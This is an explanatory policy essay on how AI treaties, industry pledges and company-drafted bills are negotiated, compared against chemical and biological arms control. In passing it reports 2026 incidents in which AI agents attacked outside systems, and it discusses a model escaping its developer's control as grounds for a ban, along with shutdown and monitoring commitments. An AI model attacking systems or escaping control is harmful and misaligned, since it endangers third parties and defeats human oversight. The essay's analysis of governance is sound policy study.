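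Brackets in a published draft show outsiders which wording is still in dispute, but not who wants which version. When the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft AI convention in December, delegations had not yet chosen between "children" and "girls" in one line of the preamble. They had also bracketed an entire article on protecting whistleblowers, and the final text does not include that article.

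Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state doesn't yet have the treaty's full obligations. Ratification often requires a parliament's consent. The European Parliament approved the AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Legislators can usually accept or reject a treaty at this stage but can't rewrite it, so a group that wants different wording has to win over a government much earlier.

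### How the Council of Europe closed its drafting group

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. A preparatory committee, CAHAI, studied the idea from 2019 to 2021. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that companies, academics and campaign groups could speak, submit written advice and join the committee's working groups, while the member states made the decisions.

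CAHAI's 2021 consultation drew over 200 participants. Most supported a binding treaty, but they disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly. A minority, particularly from business and technical organisations, feared that rigid rules would hold back innovation or fail to keep up with the technology.

A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence began negotiating the treaty in 2022. Outside organisations could observe its plenary sessions, but the US proposed limiting the drafting group to potential parties to the treaty. According to a news report cited in Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*, the US wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public.

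Accounts differ on how the committee adopted this rule. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) says the committee decided on it in September 2022. ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by a business organisation that attended the next meeting, says that Canada and the UK had supported the US proposal but the committee had never formally approved it, and that the September minutes wrongly presented it as approved.

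AlgorithmWatch and other campaign groups asked the committee in January 2023 to let them join the drafting group or at least watch it work. Four member states supported closer observation. The ICC reports that the UK and the EU then recommended keeping the rule, and the other countries agreed.

The committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, offered observers another way to take part: they would receive new drafts within days of each drafting session, with reasons for the changes, and could propose wording before and during the next plenary. This gave them a real chance to comment, and the promised explanations went further than anything the EU AI Office must give contributors to a code of practice. But observers would see a compromise only after governments had made it, and asking for a change could mean reopening a deal between several countries.

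Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) argued that the closed group conflicted with the committee's own terms of reference. Schneider replied to the observers that involving outsiders in a treaty had never meant opening every discussion to them. Privacy lets diplomats test a concession without having to defend it in the press the next day, but it also prevents voters from finding out what their government conceded. The earliest drafts gave people specific rights, including a right to human review, but the July 2023 draft did not. The governments' positions remain confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who wanted those rights removed.

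### The dispute over private companies

The closed drafting group excluded companies as well as campaigners. Meta and Microsoft, for example, attended the January 2023 plenary but could not join the drafting. Companies could still lobby their own governments, which took part in the drafting.

By December 2023 the negotiators had three options for the treaty's scope. Under Option A, it would cover all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried them out. Under Option B, it would apply directly to public authorities, and states would have to take "appropriate steps" on private companies. Under Option C, it would cover both, but states could deal with risks from companies "progressively".

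The US, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign if the treaty covered private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The committee's January 2024 meeting ended in stalemate. The US was an observer without a vote, but many of the largest AI developers are American, so the other governments had a strong reason to accommodate the US.

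Three technology trade associations wrote to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, on 24 January, the second day of that meeting. In SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), they urged him to oppose binding standards for private industry. They argued that Congress was still debating its own rules and that a treaty might conflict with companies' voluntary commitments to the White House.

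The letter is weak evidence of influence, because the US government already held this position. Hoxtell, who interviewed people about the negotiations, found that US officials had no comprehensive domestic law to guide them and thought rules on governments' own use of AI were the most feasible basis for agreement. Still, a powerful state defended the outcome the companies wanted. Campaign groups such as Access Now wanted enforceable rights and independent oversight, but no government is publicly known to have made those demands a condition of signing.

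The European Commission and many EU countries preferred a treaty with many members to a stricter one with few. The EU could accept this compromise because its own AI Act would regulate companies in Europe anyway.

Article 3 of the final text published by the Council of Europe requires states to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. States must also "address" the risks from other private activities, but each can choose whether to apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". In the declarations collected in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway commits to applying the principles to private actors, the EU says it will rely mainly on the AI Act, and Ukraine promises other measures without naming them.

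The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the AI treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls the provision a "get-out clause". Hoxtell also expects the provision to make the treaty less effective, but notes that flexibility makes it easier for more countries to join.

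The gain in membership is small so far. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, but as of 23 October only the EU had ratified, according to Overheid.nl. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three member states. The US has signed but not ratified, even though the negotiators had weakened the rules on companies partly to keep it involved.

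Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh sees the convention as "expressive hard law", a binding agreement that mostly sends a signal for now. Governments can improve their reputations by signing it without changing much at home. Once in force, the convention would set up a conference of parties to interpret the text and monitor how states apply it, and Portfolio suggests that some governments may be wary of this oversight.

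### Chemical companies and the inspection of factories

Some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make ordinary products such as ink and pesticides, so inspectors enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention would have to enter private factories. Diplomats negotiating the treaty in the 1980s therefore needed industry's knowledge, but companies feared that inspectors would learn their recipes and production methods.

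Trade associations, including the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators, and from the late 1980s governments held trial inspections at working plants. These trials answered questions that written comments could not, such as which records an inspector needed and which equipment a plant could cover without defeating the purpose of the visit. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives publicly supported a ban on chemical weapons.

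The convention, which opened for signature in 1993, reflects many of the companies' concerns. It sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how widely they have civilian uses, and it limits what inspectors may do with confidential information. When inspectors investigate a suspected violation, a site can use "managed access", which includes covering sensitive equipment and logging off computers.

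States still control the enforcement body. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that any member can request a short-notice inspection of another, and the target cannot refuse. The body's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Some council seats go to the countries with the most advanced chemical industries in their region, but companies have no seats.

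Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, American manufacturers warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the US stayed out. AI developers face no similar penalty if their home country fails to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

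Historians generally credit political changes with making a chemical weapons treaty possible. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections in 1987, and Iraq's chemical attacks during its war with Iran made a ban more urgent. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the US demand to keep a small stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Chemical companies mainly helped by making factory inspections workable and politically acceptable.

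### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed over 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. Other countries learned the programme's scale only from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989.

A group of government experts studied possible measures for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention from 1992 to 1993. From 1995 to 2001, the convention's member states negotiated a protocol that would have provided for declarations of relevant sites, visits to them, and investigations of suspected violations. The talks collapsed after the US rejected the draft in July 2001.

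PhRMA, the trade association for American drug companies, accepted investigations of suspected violations but opposed routine visits. Its members had reason to worry, because a visitor could take a tiny sample of a valuable microbe and grow more of it. Useful inspections were also harder to design than in the chemical industry, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a country can quickly grow a dangerous quantity without keeping a large stockpile.

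Wasil and colleagues give two reasons for the US rejection. In one passage they say the US wanted to protect companies' proprietary information, and in another that it thought the protocol would not detect cheating. The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, gave both reasons. The reasons are connected, because restrictions that protect trade secrets also make inspectors less likely to find a weapons programme.

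Historians disagree about how to divide the blame:

- Malcolm Dando blames Washington in *Preventing Biological Warfare* (2002), whose subtitle is *The Failure of American Leadership*.
- Kenneth Ward's article *The BWC Protocol: Mandate for Failure* (2004) finds the problem in the task that governments had set the negotiators.
- Jez Littlewood's *The Biological Weapons Convention: A Failed Revolution* (2005) spreads responsibility more widely among the states involved.

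Other disputes made agreement harder. Several developing countries wanted Western governments to loosen their controls on exports of biological equipment, but those governments refused. The US also wanted to keep parts of its biodefence research secret. Objections from drug companies strengthened the case against the protocol, but the US government had enough reasons of its own to reject it.

Several governments also held practice visits to biological sites in the 1990s, so trial inspections alone don't explain why the chemical negotiation succeeded and the biological one failed. Chemical inspectors had an easier job, and chemical companies would lose sales if their country stayed out of the treaty, while drug companies saw much less to gain.

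### Where the comparison with AI fails

The chemical treaty is an unusual success. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists it and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe as the only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements since 1945 that require verification. The European treaty has since broken down.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats chemical inspections as an important precedent. Just as a chemical weapons maker needs particular chemicals, the developer of a very large AI model needs thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors could track the chips without having to understand everything the model does.

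*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rejects this kind of comparison. It calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because the work leaves no physical traces like those of a weapons plant and because someone can copy a finished model instantly. That claim is too sweeping for the largest training runs, which need big data centres and a lot of electricity. It is more convincing for finished models, which are more like the drug companies' microbes than a stock of chemicals because a thief needs only one copy to make more.

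Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. A chemical manufacturer could support a ban on nerve gas and still sell fertiliser, but a treaty limiting the most capable AI models would restrict the products on which their developers' revenue depends. Those developers therefore have more reason to resist a treaty or to say that an inspection is impossible.

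Negotiations are also slow, and Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI may have changed by the time negotiators agree. The Council of Europe's committee took about two years to write its convention, which had not entered into force more than two years after it opened for signature. A treaty can partly deal with this by keeping its general duties fixed and letting a technical body update the details, though governments then have to trust that body.

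Negotiators have dealt with protecting trade secrets before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the nuclear inspectorate's duty to protect "commercial and industrial secrets". AI inspectors would need stricter precautions, because computer code is much easier to copy than a nuclear plant.

### What states and companies each bring

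A state can make rules for every company in its territory, including companies that opposed a treaty or did not exist when it was signed. Companies can bind only themselves, so if five developers agree to limit a dangerous kind of training, a sixth can carry on. A law that puts a treaty into effect would cover all six. A state's power largely stops at its borders, though, so it matters that China has not signed the Council of Europe's convention.

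Ratification also puts a state's promise through a public process that a company's promise lacks. Legislators can question ministers about what the treaty requires, and a parliament may have to pass laws to carry it out. A chief executive can approve a company's commitment in an afternoon and withdraw it as quickly. But a treaty can wait years for a ratification vote, or never get one.

States also tend to last longer than companies, which can merge, go bankrupt or change their strategy under a new owner. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, and none has used its right to withdraw at three months' notice. But the Soviet Union violated the convention with its weapons programme while remaining a party. Governments also abandon agreements. The US left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Russia suspended participation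 in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

Besides having technical knowledge, AI companies can change a training run or give an evaluator access within days, without waiting for a new law. Some texts, such as the Paris Call on cybersecurity, try to combine the strengths of states and companies by inviting both to sign, but signing gives a company no authority over its competitors.

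Governments could draw on the chemical negotiations to check what AI companies claim about a proposed treaty. If a developer says that inspectors could not verify a limit on training without seeing its secrets, governments could ask it to host a trial inspection at one of its data centres. Independent engineers could try to detect a staged violation while the company's staff look for leaks of confidential information. Negotiators could then use the evidence to decide what inspectors may see.

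## Agreements made with a few AI companies

An agreement with companies covers only the ones that sign, so its drafter has to consider whether each stricter sentence will make a company refuse. Very few companies build the most capable models, so a government can meet with all of them together, but each company knows that its absence from the agreement would leave an obvious gap.

### Why the most reluctant firm matters most

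In a hypothetical case, a government asks three firms to sign a safety text, and everyone agrees on how to score its strictness. Firm A will sign anything up to 2, firm B up to 5 and firm C up to 8. If the government wants all three signatures, it can't go above 2, the lowest of the three limits. If it leaves A out, it can go up to 5.

Whether 5 for two firms is better than 2 for three depends on A, the firm left out of the two-firm agreement. Leaving A out loses little if A is far behind its rivals, but it may miss the main danger if A has a very capable model and poor safeguards.

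The limits also depend on one another. B might accept 5 only if A signs too, because A could otherwise release its models sooner and win B's customers. If B's limit without A is 3, the government gains just one point by leaving A out.

The same concern can help the drafter, since a firm may accept stricter terms if its rivals must accept them too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait on its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The short trial may just be a cautious start, but a company also loses less ground during a long wait if its competitors are waiting too.

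A government can raise the limits by rewarding firms that sign or by making refusal more burdensome. Suppose signing brings a reward, such as an advantage in bidding for public contracts, and each firm would accept one extra point of strictness to get it. Or suppose a law already imposes duties on all three firms, and a firm that refuses to sign must show its compliance in a slower and less certain way. Each firm might accept three extra points to avoid that.

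| What stands behind the text | A's limit | B's limit | C's limit | Strictest text all three will sign | Strictest text B and C will sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| A reward worth 1 point | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| A legal duty worth 3 points | 5 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 8 |

A second advantage of a legal duty is that it still applies to A if A refuses to sign, so the government can write the text for B and C without leaving A free to do as it likes. But firms will give up little to avoid a duty they don't expect anyone to enforce, and a firm that hopes to get the law weakened has a reason to wait.

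Vague wording can also get every company to sign. If the commitment is to do "adequate" testing, A can read that as 2 and C as 8, and both can sign without changing their plans.

### Three agreements compared

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety promises to President Biden's administration at the White House, including a promise to have outsiders test the security of their models before release. No law required them to keep these promises.

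Three later texts show how differently such agreements can come about.

| | EU code for general-purpose AI | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Drafter | 13 independent experts | Reportedly Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | No named author; France convened the talks |
| Time taken | Just over 11 months | Five days from idea to signature | Not public; the talks followed contacts at the G7 summit on 17 June |
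| Published drafts | Three | None | None known |
| Who was heard | More than 1,400 participants, with separate workshops for providers | Technology executives, the Speaker of the House and administration officials | About 50 leaders, executives, researchers and civil society representatives |
| Signatories | More than two dozen companies by August 2025 | Six companies | Six states and ten companies, by most accounts |
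| Refusals and absences | Meta refused; xAI signed one of three chapters | Microsoft and Amazon did not sign | The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign |
| Legal effect | A voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | None | None |

The EU code is by far the most detailed of the three, and the only one backed by a law. That fits the illustration but doesn't prove it, because the texts also had different sponsors, drafters and aims.

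### Who signed the EU code

The European Commission's list of signatories to the code in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, along with many small companies. Meta had already refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

The Act still applies to Meta, so the Commission could publish a code that Meta disliked. Likewise, the government in the illustration can write a text for B and C when a law still covers A.

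Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It supported that chapter but called the copyright chapter overreach. Because it did not sign the copyright and transparency chapters, it must demonstrate its compliance in those areas separately. Letting companies sign by chapter means that a company that objects to the copyright chapter can still commit to the one on safety. The drawback is that companies can leave out the chapters that don't suit them.

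The Act also favors companies that sign a code. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must take the company's commitments under a code into account when setting the fine. The Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

These incentives led most of the large developers to sign, including several that had objected to parts of the drafts. Meta refused, even though the chairs had already added exemptions and weakened the duty to publish. Such concessions can lower the standard for other companies without persuading the reluctant one to sign.

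### The White House Accord

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the Accord to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September. Zuckerberg then discussed a set of principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and sent a draft to other executives before they met President Trump on 29 September. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) reported that five people familiar with the meeting had confirmed the outline of this account to Politico, and that two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment, so the account rests on several unnamed sources.

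Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the page. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists what it asks of each company:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

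The structure is sensible because each layer can catch a failure in the one before, and it is harder to withhold information from a board committee that hears from an outside auditor. But the Accord sets no penalties or timeline, as Stan notes, and NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that it gives few details of how the checks and audits will work. Each company decides what an auditor may see, and the four layers don't specify what level of danger should stop a release.

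The people involved described the result differently. *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports Musk as saying that the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework", although the Accord calls for an independent auditor. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. These differences would be expected if vague wording had brought the signatories together.

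*Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, which relays reporting by Politico and Business Insider, says that Zuckerberg had opposed an independent AI regulator in an August call with Trump. The regulator would have been modelled on FINRA, the non-profit body that supervises American stockbrokers. Zuckerberg also thought each company should set its own pace of development. The Accord, which is about 300 words long, creates no regulator and sets no common pace.

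Defenders of the agreement can point out that it brought together, within days, six companies whose leaders disagreed sharply about slowing down. A text that took 11 months to write would have come too late to address the summer's incidents, in which AI agents attacked outside systems. Zuckerberg also presented the agreement as a first step that the whole industry could accept.

But that first step may shape later ones. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Accord leaves open whether its measures will become law. If Congress starts from these four layers, the companies will have chosen the law's outline before anyone else could comment on it.

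### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is separate from the older Paris Call on cybersecurity. President Emmanuel Macron announced it after a meeting of about 50 people, held largely by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and civil society representatives took part, so the organisers heard from a wider group than the Accord's drafters did. However, the meeting took place on the day of signing, and attending it is different from commenting on a draft.

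Sources differ on who signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, a dpa-AFX news agency report, lists the same six countries and cites the French presidency.

The Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the signatories in the first French announcement but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. It lists the nine countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, so the Dutch government may have listed participants as signatories, or the three countries may have agreed too late for the French announcement. Neither list includes the US, China, Google or Meta, although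 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the talks.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is more specific than anything in the White House Accord, and it covers the stages at which some of the 2026 incidents occurred.

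The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives evaluators little access today could argue that the second condition allows it to continue.

Governments undertook to offer secure channels for whistleblowers and recognised the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale harm. Governments, researchers and developers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, it would help outsiders compare companies.

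The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions in the French presidency's announcement. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. This flexibility helps countries sign a joint declaration but makes a common framework harder to build.

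Comparing the signatures of six large developers across the three agreements shows that strictness alone can't explain who signs.

| Company | EU code | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| xAI | One chapter | Signed | Did not sign |
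| Meta | Refused | Signed | Did not sign |

Meta's record fits the illustration well, since it signed only the short text that its own chief executive had reportedly written. Microsoft's record doesn't fit, because it accepted the far more demanding EU code and so can hardly have found the Accord too strict. It may have disliked the Accord's text or author, or seen no advantage in signing. A missing signature therefore doesn't by itself show that a drafter asked for too much.

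### When a company writes the first draft

Companies also write proposals for others to adopt. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that it appeared in the same week as a draft bill from two members of Congress, when policymakers in Washington were looking for a federal approach. A complete proposal is attractive at such a moment because legislators can start editing at once, but they may then focus on its details and overlook what it leaves out.

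In October, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft federal bill. The draft wasn't public, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes its main provisions. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents and let registered outside evaluators review them regularly. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce.

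The government could block a model only if all of these conditions were met:

- The model could foreseeably, and soon, cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
- The danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
- The Department of Commerce persuaded a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

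These conditions would protect a developer from an official who overreacted to a minor fault. They would also make the power hard to use, because the government would have to show a judge how likely a catastrophe was, using evidence that mostly belongs to the company. Baker Botts says that none of the incidents the leading companies had disclosed caused damage or deaths on that scale. But the test concerns foreseeable harm, so an incident that did little damage could still help prove a serious risk.

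The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. By 30 November, when Amodei published his own outline for legislation, he wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, according to InfoCom. He also proposed a broader power than the one in the October draft, to block the training or use of any model that passed set capability limits without matching safeguards.

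The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes a spokesperson who called the bill's provisions "sensible policies" that Congress should act on. The company would not say how lawmakers had received the bill. Because the draft was private, outsiders had to rely on summaries by journalists and lawyers, and could not comment as they might on a published bill.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) links the proposal to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published eight days earlier.

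To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N pieces of text that actually came next, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, a model that assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive pieces of text has a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a value that developers agree not to go below until they have the required safeguards.

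Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a common standard. Companies divide text into pieces differently and may test their models on different material. InfoCom, relaying a TechCrunch article, reports that Pachocki himself accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

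This example supports both sides of the argument about companies as drafters. OpenAI has trained many of these models and knows how perplexity changes as they improve, and its chief scientist could identify flaws that a legislator might miss. But the company also proposed a measure that it already uses and others cannot check. The example doesn't show that this choice favours OpenAI's own models, although outsiders can't easily rule that out.

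The risk grows when the same company proposes both the measure and the limit. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. So an independent body could still set it, after testing several companies' models on text that none of those companies had chosen.

### Research on regulatory capture

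In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek rules because they keep competitors out. Regulatory capture can therefore produce rules that are too strict for newcomers, as well as rules that are too weak for everyone.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or an overemphasis on certain goals. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and companies' control over information in 9. These counts reflect what experts have noticed and don't measure how often companies succeed.

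Company-written drafts are a clear case of agenda-setting, but that alone does not make them regulatory capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which he edited with David Moss. To diagnose capture, a researcher should be able to say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have caused the move.

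The White House Accord meets only part of this test. If the reports are right, an executive from a company the Accord covers deliberately shaped its text. But the Trump administration had already rejected calls for more oversight, so it may not have been planning anything stricter for the Accord to replace. The case for capture would be much stronger if officials had been preparing to adopt a FINRA-style regulator and dropped the idea because of Zuckerberg's call with Trump.

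The EU code is better evidence that policy changed, because successive drafts weakened the duty to publish safety reports after providers complained. People still disagree about whether the public interest required full publication.

Critics also accuse companies of wanting rules that harm their rivals. Vice President JD Vance warned that calls for regulation could be a "Trojan horse" for the firms that would benefit. The French developer Mistral, quoted in The Indian Express's *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*, said some established companies were pushing for rules designed to favour them over competitors.

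The charge is plausible, but it fits some proposals better than others. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. A new company would have years to grow before it reached either figure. A shared technical standard could harm newcomers more, because a safe model that works differently might fail a test built around the methods of today's leading companies.

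### When rivals agree on standards

Competition law makes agreements between AI companies harder to make. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, restricts agreements between competitors that limit trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat a joint commitment to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. This legal risk comes from coordinating with rivals, so a company may still decide on its own to delay a model.

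On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower development and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. The heads of OpenAI, xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) and Google DeepMind publicly supported his call. Six days later, four people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm to paying subscribers, who might get fewer improvements for the same price.

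Public support for an essay is much less than a contract, and the plaintiffs would need to prove that the companies had reached an agreement. Company lawyers still have a reason to be cautious, because a joint safety promise could become evidence in the case.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to do so.

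Accounts also differ on how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

Existing law probably allows some cooperation. In 2014, US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that position as a useful model for AI but warns that it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Two companies could probably warn each other about a new way to defeat their safeguards. It is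 less clear that the law would allow OpenAI's proposed capability limits, because they would restrict what each company may build.

The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. As of July 2026, they had asked for public comments on a replacement but had not issued one, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The same commentary argues that competition authorities should care about safety tests because a company that helps set a capability threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether existing principles were enough.

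Competition law could improve these agreements if it changed who took part. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under a waiver from competition law. The leading companies would find it harder to use a standard against their rivals if a public body ran the meetings, invited smaller developers and independent specialists, and published the drafts. Companies would still need to keep prices and product plans out of the discussion.

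A law could avoid most of the problem. If Congress required every large developer to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, the companies would not need an agreement with one another.

### What signatories have done since signing

The record of the 2023 White House commitments gives some idea of what voluntary promises achieve. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A low score can mean that a company acted without disclosing it, which is likely in security, but outsiders can't credit undisclosed work.

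Since signing the White House Accord, OpenAI has agreed terms with four outside assessors and linked this assessment programme to the Accord. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the promise to develop standards when he backed Pachocki's proposal for common limits. The company has published its perplexity results over time, although it regards them as commercially sensitive.

Anthropic has started to assess the risks of training and using models internally. It also moved the start of training for its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and the model's alignment with human intentions. Anthropic says it is assigning more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Gupta's *Anthropic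 CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company much.

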